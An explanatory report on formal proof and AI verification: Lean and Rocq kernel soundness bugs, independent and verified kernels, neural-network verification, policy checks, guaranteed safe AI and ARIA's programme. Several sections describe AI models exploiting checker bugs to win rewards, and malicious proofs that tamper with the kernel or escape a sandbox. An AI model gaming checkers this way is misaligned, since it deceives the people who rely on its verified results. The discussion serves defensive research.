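Patrick Hulin had found another soundness bug in Lean's kernel a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the fix on 22 July. After the Collatz disproof, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to search the kernel for more faults and found several within days.

Three more routes to a false theorem followed in August, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains how each one worked. The causes were quite different:

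- The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing. It combined its earlier answers, so if A matched B and B matched C, it took A to match C. But its test sometimes misses a match, so the answer about A and C could depend on what it had compared before, and a crafted proof could exploit the inconsistency.
- The kernel skipped a safety check when it couldn't work out whether an expression was a logical statement or ordinary data. It should have rejected the expression.
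- The runtime counts how many places use each piece of data, so that it can free the memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits. With at least 18 GB of free memory, a proof could push it past its maximum, and the kernel would then use memory that the runtime had already freed.

The Lean team released fixes for all three on 21 August. The same update replaced an outdated version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Older versions have bugs that can occasionally make Lean accept a false statement.

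Rocq had similar problems. In 2026, researchers using Claude to look for soundness bugs in it found seven ways to prove a false statement. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, attributes several of Rocq's soundness bugs to how its kernel handles pattern matching in recursive functions, which are functions that call themselves. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems.

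### Does capable AI make "checked by computer" meaningless?

Buzzard's Xena sums up an increasingly common sceptical view that a Lean proof doesn't tell us much, because Lean has had a soundness bug and could well have more, and AI models exploit whatever gets them a reward. Buzzard thinks the truth is subtler, but there is a serious argument behind this view.

For decades, soundness bugs did little harm because hardly anyone wanted to exploit them. A mathematician usually believes the theorem and wants to know why it is true, and normal proofs almost never contain the odd constructions that trigger these bugs. But rewarding an AI model for every accepted proof can train it to use those constructions.

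The last section's formula b / (g + b) also gives the share of accepted proofs that exploit the checker, if b is the probability that an attempt does so. That share is highest when good proofs are hard to find. If the theorem is false, g is zero and every accepted proof is an exploit. A soundness bug is therefore most likely to mislead people on a famous open problem, where the checker's verdict also matters most.

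AI models are also good at this kind of attack. After Selsam reported the bug in how the kernel combined its answers, an OpenAI agent produced two exploits for it. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes de Moura as expecting more cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

The consequences could go beyond mathematics. Brossard notes that the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, requires a mathematical proof that the product matches its specification. A manufacturer that had used Lean for this would need to recheck the proof with a repaired kernel.

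But the need to check again is also an argument for proof, because anyone can keep old proofs as files and run them all through the repaired kernel. Legitimate proofs will normally pass, while any that exploit the repaired bug will fail. The faults in August needed deliberately constructed input, so they gave little reason to doubt proofs written in the ordinary way. De Moura also stresses that the Collatz disproof exploited a programming mistake, not a contradiction in Lean's logic.

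The 2026 bugs show that a single successful check is weak evidence when whoever wrote the proof may have been trying to fool the checker, though computer-checked proofs still have value. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, takes the same view. It distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user, and puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the malicious category.

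### Separating the proof from its author

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file. These programs can find proofs automatically, but they run in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious one can interfere with the kernel's memory or switch off the check.

The Lean guide recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that may be malicious. It checks the finished proof separately, so the program that produced the proof has no access to the kernel that verifies it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the kernel fixes from July and early August, including six for confirmed or possible soundness bugs. Separate checking would have prevented exploits of four of these bugs, but not of the Collatz bug or one other, because those exploits were part of the proof itself.

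Some Lean users suggested removing the ability to send definitions directly to the kernel, which would have blocked the Collatz disproof. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could bypass the front end by writing the stored proof file directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

Newer versions of Lean run the separate check in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. The sandbox depends on the operating system, so a flaw like those OpenAI found in Linux might let a malicious program escape.

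### Checking the axioms

Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem. Checking this list immediately exposes Trail of Bits' short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, because it contains an axiom beyond the three standard ones, which means that the proof relies on the compiler.

An axiom report can't detect a bug in the kernel, however. Brossard used the Collatz bug to prove that 0 = 1, and Lean reported that the theorem depended on no axioms at all. The different checks catch different tricks, as Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, shows with a set of tiny Lean files, several of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The table below gives three of Sonny's results and adds the Collatz bug as it was before the fix:

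| Problem with the proof | List of axioms | Second check with Lean's own kernel | Nanoda, allowing only the standard axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| It contains a placeholder for a missing step | Shows the placeholder | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| It switched off the kernel | Shows nothing unusual | Rejects it | Stops with an error |
| It exploits the Collatz bug | Shows nothing unusual | Accepts it | An up-to-date version rejects it |
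| It changes the meaning of "+" | Shows nothing unusual | Accepts it | Accepts it |

The last problem is a misleading statement, not a faulty proof, so a person has to read the definitions to find it.

### Do independent checkers help?

Writing two days after the Collatz fix, Paulson doubted the value of independent checkers and knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. Lean stores each proof in full so that other programs can check it, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it has broken down too.

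The evidence since then is better but mixed. Nanoda caught all the programming mistakes that Selsam found in the kernel in the days after the Collatz disproof. In August, it caught both exploits of the bug involving combined answers, and the bug in the runtime's counter didn't affect it because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. But according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), nanoda also accepted the false proof that relied on the skipped safety check. People were deliberately looking for all of these bugs, so Paulson could still object that nanoda has yet to expose a false result that somebody presented as real.

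Unlike majority voting among several programs, using two checkers requires a proof to pass both. Adding a checker can therefore never make it easier for a false proof to get through, but how much protection it adds depends on whether the checkers have the same faults. Lean4lean, another checker for Lean, had the Collatz bug too, because its developer had copied that part of the official design. Ron and colleagues found the same problem of shared failures among coding agents.

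The July disproof also shows that two checkers with unrelated bugs can both accept the same proof if it exploits both bugs. This would almost never happen by chance, but an attacker can write such a proof. The attacker needs two bugs instead of one, which is harder but clearly possible. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore advises people who check possibly malicious proofs to keep both Lean and nanoda up to date.

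### Smaller kernels

Paulson's own remedy is to put less in the kernel. Many proof assistants are based on a design by the computer scientist Robin Milner, in which the rest of the program can create theorems only through the kernel, which applies a few basic rules.

Lean's kernel has this role too, but it also contains rules for complicated data types, including the nested types behind the Collatz bug. In Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants, developers build such types outside the kernel, from simpler axioms. This is tedious. To define a recursive function, for example, they have to prove that a function with the required behaviour exists. But the kernel still checks each step, so an error in the construction can't produce a contradiction. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

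This is a good argument for new projects, but it doesn't help much with the millions of lines of mathematics already written in Lean. The Lean team is simplifying the official kernel and writing simpler alternatives. An independent checker also gives some of the benefit of a small kernel, because people can understand and test it separately from the rest of Lean.

### Proving the checker correct

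de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a more direct remedy. Since October 2026, Lean has come with four additional kernels, and users can run a proof through all of them with one command. One of them, con-leche, is written in Lean and has a proof of consistency. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, who works for the organisation that develops Lean.

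The theorem is that for everything con-leche accepts, there is a matching structure in set theory in which all the accepted statements are true. No structure can make 0 = 1 true, so if con-leche followed its verified code and still accepted 0 = 1, set theory itself would be contradictory. The theorem therefore rules out the kind of programming mistake in the kernel's code that caused the Collatz bug.

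This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof. If that kernel had an undiscovered bug, an AI could in principle have exploited the bug to produce a false consistency proof. The close supervision makes this unlikely, and people can also check the proof with other kernels.

Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which aren't verified. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and used a verification tool to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The two versions use different compilers and runtimes, so one compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both. This is better than writing the same program twice and hoping for different mistakes, because the versions differ in the parts that nobody has verified.

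Even a perfect kernel depends on the logic it implements. Earlier researchers proved that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory plus infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" is consistent. These are infinities so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show that Lean's logic and this extended set theory also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Collatz conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem are both statements of this kind. So for such theorems, trusting Lean's logic requires no more than trusting a version of set theory that mathematicians have long studied.

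The size of Lean projects is the more pressing problem. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and some Lean users are proposing libraries of over a billion. If checking time grew in proportion, a billion lines would take about 11 hours. De Moura writes that running external kernels the current way won't work at that scale, and that they will need a way to recheck only the parts that have changed.

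## Can guarantees cover AI models themselves and their actions in the world?

The proofs in earlier sections are about the outputs of AI models, such as programs and theorems. A proof about the model itself would also cover answers it has not given yet. This is possible in principle because a trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function. It multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple operation to each sum and repeats this for several layers. Researchers have been proving theorems about such functions for about ten years.

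### Local robustness

Most of these theorems are about small changes to a single input. Suppose a network classifies a photo x as a stop sign. Its decision is locally robust within a distance ε if the following is true:

*For every input x′ in which each number differs from the matching number in x by at most ε, the network makes the same decision for x′ as for x.*

The numbers in a photo are the brightness values of its pixels. Researchers became interested in this property after finding in 2013 that changes too small for a person to see could make a network misclassify a photo.

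Local robustness is easy to specify because nobody has to define what a stop sign looks like. The standard is the network's decision on the original photo, x. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a robustness proof only guarantees that it will keep making the same mistake when the pixels change slightly. The proof also covers only photos that are nearly identical to x.

### A proof about a tiny network

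Here is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

*h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)*

*h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)*

*y = h₁ − h₂*

Suppose it advises an aircraft to climb if y is positive and to descend otherwise. For the input (1, 0.5), h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 0.5 and y is 1, so the advice is to climb.

One way to prove this decision robust for ε = 0.1 is bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The first input lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second between 0.4 and 0.6, so h₁ is between 1.3 and 1.7, and h₂ is between 0.3 and 0.7. The output is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6. These few calculations prove that the output is positive for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

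With ε = 0.3, the same method fails. h₁ is at least 0.9 and h₂ is at most 1.1, so the method shows only that y is at least −0.2, which doesn't rule out the network advising a descent. In fact, y never falls below 0.4. The calculation was too pessimistic because h₁ is smallest when x₁ is 0.7, while h₂ is largest when x₁ is 1.3, and x₁ can't have both values at once. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" when their approximations are too loose, though they work well in practice.

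One remedy is to split the problem at x₁ = 1. If x₁ is between 0.7 and 1, then h₁ is at least 0.9 and h₂ is at most 0.8, so y is at least 0.1. If x₁ is between 1 and 1.3, then h₁ is at least 1.2 and h₂ is at most 1.1, so y is also at least 0.1. The two halves cover every case, which completes the proof. For ε = 0.6, no split can produce a proof, because the input (1, −0.1) gives y = −0.2, which changes the decision.

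Splitting quickly produces too many cases to check. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 cases, but a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving them all would give 2^3072. The best tools split only where it helps most. They also track how each unit depends on the inputs. In the example, this would show that when both units are positive, x₁ cancels out and y is 2x₂.

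### Collision avoidance

The best-known early success was with ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. One experimental version replaced a table of about two gigabytes with 45 small networks. Each network has 300 hidden units and takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. It scores five possible instructions, and the aircraft follows the instruction with the lowest score.

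In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. One was that the network never reports "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This is much stronger than local robustness, because it covers a whole class of situations instead of small changes to one. The researchers proved several of the properties and found inputs that violated others. Some checks took days, and others did not finish.

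ACAS Xu suited this method because it had only five inputs and each, unlike a pixel, had a physical meaning, so engineers could write down what the network should do. But even a complete set of these proofs would not show that two aircraft never collide, because that also depends on how quickly the aircraft turn and what the other pilot does, which are outside the network.

### How large can a verified network be?

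Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Thirteen tools took part, compared with eight teams the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers had Claude Code write over two months, came second with 3,108.

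These figures depend on the choice of questions, and the networks are small by current standards:

| Network | Parameters | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | Is the advice acceptable in every situation of a certain kind? |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Does the label stay the same if every pixel changes very slightly? |
| VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 | 138 million | Does the label stay the same if certain pixels change, from one up to all 150,528 values? |
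| Frontier language models | Up to trillions | None in the competition |

The vision transformers are the most relevant comparison, since language models are transformers too. They are shallow and narrow by design, because transformers are hard to verify, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A language model with a trillion parameters is about 13 million times larger than these vision transformers. It is also about 7,000 times larger than VGG-16, for which the competition had only 18 questions.

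Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result from the competition's winner, none from Vibecheck and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Agate, an unfinished tool with a last-minute bug, had 955. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

Rounding causes another problem, because many tools model the network with exact arithmetic, but the computer running it rounds numbers. An input very close to the boundary between two decisions may therefore be a counterexample in the model but not on the computer, or vice versa. This is a milder form of the mistake made when the absolute-value function is proved correct for unbounded integers, although a computer's integers are bounded.

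Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks make more mistakes. One network from the competition sorts small images into ten classes. When its developers trained it for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, it classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would stay correct under any such change. When they trained it for changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

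Text adds a difficulty that larger computers won't remove, because the size of an edit doesn't show how much the meaning changes. A slight change in brightness doesn't change what a stop sign means, but adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing every word. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that there is no adequate mathematical model of such changes in meaning. It also finds that verification methods so far apply only to small networks, but predicts that checking individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible.

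### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee but works on much larger networks. Instead of classifying a photo once, the system adds random noise to many copies, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the most common answer with probability p, the answer can't change within this distance:

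*R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)*

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p, and distance is straight-line distance calculated over all the pixels together. For σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

This is because the noisy copies of two similar photos overlap a lot. Moving the photo by a distance of 0.5 changes the mix of noisy copies only a little, so the probability of the original answer can fall from 99% to about 91% at worst. The photo would have to move by at least 1.16 for that probability to fall to 50%, where another answer could win.

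Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it by sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, a version of the rule of three shows with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 99.993%, which makes R about 3.8σ. Ten times as many samples would only raise R to about 4.3σ. Because the confidence is 99.9%, the certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong due to an unlucky sample. It also applies only to the system that adds noise and takes a vote, which is usually less accurate than the original network. However, the method only has to run the network, not analyse its parameters.

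Some researchers look for limits on how often a language model produces an unsafe answer. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a reliable upper bound on the probability of a rare event, which it distinguishes from proving robustness. Such a bound could be very useful, but somebody still has to decide which answers are unsafe. Unless the bound holds for every prompt, it also depends on which prompts the model receives.

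### Could people understand the model instead?

Engineers verify a large program by proving things about its parts and then combining those proofs. To do the same with a neural network, they would need to know what its parts are and what each one does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to find this out.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the year to December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its priorities from fully understanding the mechanisms of the company's models towards research likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the urgency is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from reading what they write. Smith and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had reported a similar move away from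 ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

Some researchers are still optimistic about understanding whole networks. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that early networks looked tangled mostly because of fixable design flaws and weak tools. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, it will help people investigate models, but a proof needs more than descriptions such as "this neuron responds to cat faces", which summarise the examples somebody looked at. A theorem would have to state exactly what the neuron does on every input, including inputs designed to cause errors.

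### What would it mean to prove a chatbot harmless?

The competition includes one set of questions about text, called safeNLP, which covers two small classifiers that could act as filters for chatbots. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, so that the chatbot can answer honestly, as EU law requires. The other recognises certain medical questions.

A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies. For each sentence, the researchers generated variations with typos, different words and different phrasing. They then drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all the variations. A verifier tries to prove that the network gives every point in the box the right label.

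A successful proof covers infinitely many points, but most of them don't correspond to any sentence. A paraphrase that nobody generated may also lie outside the box. The proof also relies on the much larger language model that produced the numbers, without verifying it. Even so, this is a favourable case, because people can largely agree on which sentences ask whether the speaker is a robot.

They agree much less about what "harmless" means. The same instructions for a drug overdose may help a nurse and endanger someone else, so the text alone doesn't determine whether an answer is harmful. If harm means an outcome worse than if the AI had done nothing, then an assistant that notices a dangerous combination of medicines and fails to mention it has done no harm. Choosing a different baseline, such as what a good pharmacist would have done, requires the judgement that the definition was supposed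 to replace.

"Honest" is no easier to define formally. An honest person can be mistaken, so honesty can't just mean that every statement is true. If it means that a model states only what it believes, proving it would require reading the model's beliefs from its parameters, which researchers have no agreed way to do. True statements can also mislead, such as "No study has found this pill dangerous" when nobody has studied it.

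### Checking answers against a written policy

Formal checks on free text are more practical if the requirement is narrower. Suppose a company's policy allows parental leave for full-time employees who have worked there for at least 12 months. A language model translates this into logic:

*eligible if and only if (full-time and months ≥ 12)*

A person reviews the rule. Later, an employee tells the company's chatbot, "I work full-time and started 11 months ago. Can I take parental leave?" The chatbot answers yes. Before the employee sees this, a language model translates the conversation into "full-time", "months = 11" and "eligible", and a solver checks these against the rule. Together they contradict the rule, so the system blocks the answer. If the employee hadn't said when they started, the solver would find that the answer could be right or wrong, and the chatbot could ask for the start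 date.

Amazon sells a system of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, and advertises accuracy of up to 99%. In 2025, Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon reported soundness of more than 99% on their benchmarks, meaning the system accepted fewer than 1% of the answers it should not have accepted. To achieve this, the system translates each answer several times and uses logic to check that the translations are equivalent.

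The solver's step is exact, so errors come mainly from translation. If the employee writes "I joined in early January and it's now late December", and the translator records 12 months, the solver will correctly apply the rule to the wrong number. Repeating the translation may not help if the model misreads a phrase every time. So the whole check has an error rate, which people have to measure by testing.

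Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day and 5% of them break the policy. If the check misses 1% of those 5,000, customers will receive 50 wrong answers a day marked as correct. That may be a great improvement, but it falls well short of the guarantee that "automated reasoning" suggests. The check also ignores anything the policy doesn't mention, so an insulting answer about parental leave could still pass.

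### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want formal guarantees for AI systems that act in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI". Its 17 authors include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guarantee of this kind has three components:

- a world model of the AI system and its surroundings
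- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound that others can check

In the world model for a self-driving delivery cart, for example, the cart might travel at 10 metres per second at most, react within half a second and slow by at least 4 metres per second every second when it brakes. The specification is that it never hits a stationary object. The cart travels up to 5 metres before it starts to brake and up to another 12.5 metres while braking, so a verifier can prove that it meets the specification if it always starts reacting to objects when they are at least 17.5 metres ahead.

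On ice, the cart might slow by only 2 metres per second every second and need 30 metres to stop. The proof would still be valid, but the cart would hit the object. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend making the world model cautious, so that it allows for more than will probably happen. A model that includes ice would make the cart brake 30 metres from the object, but it would also cause many unnecessary stops on dry roads.

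Their definition doesn't require certainty. The verifier may prove that the system never violates the specification, or it may give an upper limit on the probability that it does. In the weakest version, it gives an estimate of that limit which becomes more accurate with more computing power. All of these are relative to the world model. If δ is the limit that the verifier has proved and μ is the probability that the real world departs from the model, then:

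*Probability of harm ≤ δ + μ*

Suppose the proved limit for the cart is one accident in a billion trips, but on one trip in 10,000 the road is more slippery than the model allows. The formula then guarantees only that accidents happen on no more than about one trip in 10,000. A better world model could lower this limit, but a better proof would hardly change it. People can estimate μ only from observation, so estimating it has the same difficulties as testing. Showing with 95% confidence that μ is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trips on which the road is never too slippery.

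This is still an advantage over counting accidents, because engineers can measure how slippery roads are before anybody gets hurt. The approach also avoids having to understand a huge neural network, because the guarantee applies to a whole system, which can include ordinary software that checks what the AI proposes to do. The cart's AI could be any size if a simple verified program always applies the brakes in time (the next section discusses such arrangements).

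Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in very capable AI, partly because such a system might recognise that it is being tested. They compare the situation with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. The failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

### Andrew Dickson's objections

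The critic Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs of this kind will not protect people from the AI risks that matter most, at least in the near future. Dickson accepts that formal verification is useful for software. The software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 went through formal checks, but these covered only errors in the code, not the landing itself or a broken transistor. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

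Dickson's main objection is that nobody has a good enough world model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, one would have to predict what it does in a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, which was about the limit of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage. Society is even harder to model. For example, whether a chatbot's answer spreads misinformation depends on who repeats it, to whom and in what context.

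Even a perfect model of the world needs data on the starting conditions to make predictions. In 2024, Google researchers published a map of about one millionth of a human brain, which took years of work and 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson concludes that the data needed to predict how a particular person will respond to something will not be available soon.

A proof about a physical machine rests on premises that the proof can't establish. A buyer can check every line of a proof that a DNA synthesiser design is safe, but can't check that the machine in the laboratory matches the design, with no defects or secret changes. A user of an online chatbot can check even less, because the company could run a different model from the one in the proof.

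The comparison with bridges also supports Dickson's position. Structural engineers use models to estimate how much load a bridge can carry and then add a safety margin, but they don't claim to have proved that the bridge will stand.

### The replies

Defenders of the approach answer that Dickson has chosen needlessly hard problems. They say a manufacturer could make DNA synthesis safer without simulating a human body, by proving that a synthesiser never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens. Their other examples are computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time.

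This is a good reply because it replaces a question about biology with one about software and a list. But the guarantee becomes much narrower. It doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, so biologists still have to judge whether the list is long enough. It also doesn't cover a customer who orders harmless-looking fragments and joins them together.

Another reply is that the guarantee was always meant to be relative to a model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to define, and they suggest using several world models and specifications at once when people are unsure which is right. An engineer can work out the worst that could happen without predicting exactly what will happen. The cart's designers, for example, need only a lower limit on friction and don't have to explain how ice behaves.

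Such limits are available for braking distances, but useful ones for human behaviour are much harder to find. If a model of human behaviour allows for everything a reader might do with a chatbot's answer, it will allow for terrible outcomes from almost any answer, and only a chatbot that never replies could be proved safe. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which problems allow a model that is conservative enough to trust and precise enough to be useful.

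The competition on neural networks includes a small example of this, a set of questions about whether a controller with a few hundred parameters keeps a simulated quadcopter stable. The world model is itself a small neural network, trained to approximate how the quadcopter moves in two dimensions. The verifier can prove stability for this approximation, but only flight data can show how closely it matches a real quadcopter.

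Dickson also doubted that AI would help much before it was too late, which has been half right so far. AI now writes proofs on a scale that hardly anyone expected in 2024, as the projects on open-source libraries and Signal show. But those projects are about software, where the processor's manual supplies most of the world model, so they are little evidence that AI can model a virus or an electorate well enough for a proof.

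### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI, and runs until the end of 2027. Innovate UK's early call for applicants, *Safeguarded AI*, describes the original aim of combining scientific world models and proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that understands and reduces the risks of other AI agents. It would provide the kind of quantitative guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

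ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have spent £18 million developing specialised AI to write the models and proofs. It did so shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon be able to do most of the work anyway. The money went to tools that help people and AI agents write, store and check formal models.

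ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* sets out the programme's revised plan of May 2026. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, writes that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient instead, starting with cybersecurity. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had also assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be false.

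ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though existing projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, could continue to their scheduled end. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In its call for proposals, ARIA asked for machine-checked proofs of important security properties, with clearly stated assumptions about what an attacker can do.

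The reason ARIA gives for the change is the speed of AI progress, not any failure to build world models. Still, the programme has moved towards the problems that Dickson considered suitable for proof. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. For scientific models of systems whose causes are uncertain, such as epidemics and the climate, the plan suggests that verification may have to establish consistency instead of correctness.

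The plan also treats one of Dickson's objections as an open problem. Ammann writes that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in question and not another one. Cryptography and secure hardware may help, for instance by letting a computer show which program it is running. But a secure chip can only identify the software, so somebody still has to inspect physical parts such as brakes.

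## When can proof replace testing, and when do they work best together?

A company that has a proof about an AI-written program will want to know which tests it can stop running. A proof can replace the tests of a requirement under four conditions:

- People can state the requirement precisely.
- The mathematical model matches the conditions in which people will use the output.
- The trusted base is small, and people have examined it too.
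- The proof is about the same version that people use.

If a condition fails, the proof may still be worth having, but somebody has to cover the gap in another way. Here is how five kinds of AI output measure up:

| Output | Precise requirement? | Faithful model? | Small, examined trusted base? | Same version in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proof | Yes, once people have checked the definitions | Yes, there is no outside world to model | Yes, with several kernels | Yes |
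| Compression routine | Yes, for getting the original file back | Yes | Possible, though lean-zip's runtime had a bug | Yes, if the proof covers the compiled program |
| Cryptographic protocol | Yes, for a stated kind of attacker | Partly, since it usually leaves out timing | About 26,000 lines for Signal | Not yet for Signal's phone apps |
| Driving decision | For some rules, such as stopping distance | For the brakes, but not for other road users | No, it includes the sensors | Only until the next update |
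| Medical answer | Only for narrow rules, such as a maximum dose | No | Only for the narrow rules | Only until the next update |

Testing examples was never a good substitute for proof in research mathematics. The formula n² + n + 41, for instance, gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 41². Once several proof-checking kernels have accepted a proof and people have checked the statement it proves, testing more examples adds almost nothing.

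A proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original can replace tests of whether users get their files back. But a program that leaves every file unchanged also satisfies that theorem, so the proof doesn't show that a compression routine saves any space. No lossless program can make every file smaller, because there are 2^n files of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, so two files would have to share a compressed version. How much space a routine saves depends on what files people have, so testers have to measure it.

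A proof has less testing to replace when the system is a cryptographic protocol. Testers can confirm that two phones exchange messages correctly, but sending more messages can't show that an eavesdropper is unable to read them.

Proof covers much less of a medical answer. A verified program could stop an AI from ever recommending more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day to an adult. But a patient with liver disease may need a lower limit, and only studies of patients can show whether the AI's advice makes people better. A driving decision is somewhere in between. Engineers can prove that a car brakes in time for any object its sensors detect, but they have to test whether the sensors detect a child in a dark coat at dusk.

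### What aircraft makers can stop testing

Aviation has official rules for replacing tests with proofs, set out in DO-333, the formal methods supplement to the software standard DO-178C. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus has used proof in place of some tests for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M.

An Airbus engineer first writes in logic what each small function must do. If a function limits a rudder command to 20 degrees either way, for example, the requirement could be that the output equals the input within those limits and the nearer limit otherwise. An engineer then writes the function in C, and a tool tries to prove that it meets the requirement. This replaces unit tests, in which engineers try each function on selected normal and abnormal inputs. Airbus found that proof took less effort overall, partly because the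 tool can repeat the proof when the code changes. The company first did this in 2002, according to Military Embedded Systems, and needed special permission from regulators until the new rules came out.

Airbus still tests how the functions work together, because its engineers write the requirements for the whole program in ordinary language. It also tests timing and anything that depends on the hardware. The proofs apply to the C code, so engineers must also analyse the compiler's output to confirm that the proved properties hold for the program on the aircraft. Brown, Delseny and colleagues described the supplement in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* while a committee was still drafting it. They expected testing to remain mandatory for the final program and to be the main way of checking it.

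Developers also have to show that their checks were thorough. With tests, they measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If no test ran a certain line, there may be a missing test, a missing requirement or a line that shouldn't be there. Proving a program doesn't involve running it, so DO-333 asks for other evidence:

- a proof that covers each requirement completely, with a justification for every assumption
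- a demonstration that the requirements specify an output for every input condition
- a check that no output depends on an input that it shouldn't depend on
- a review to find code that serves no requirement

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that only this evidence of thoroughness changes, and that developers still have to establish the same things about the final program.

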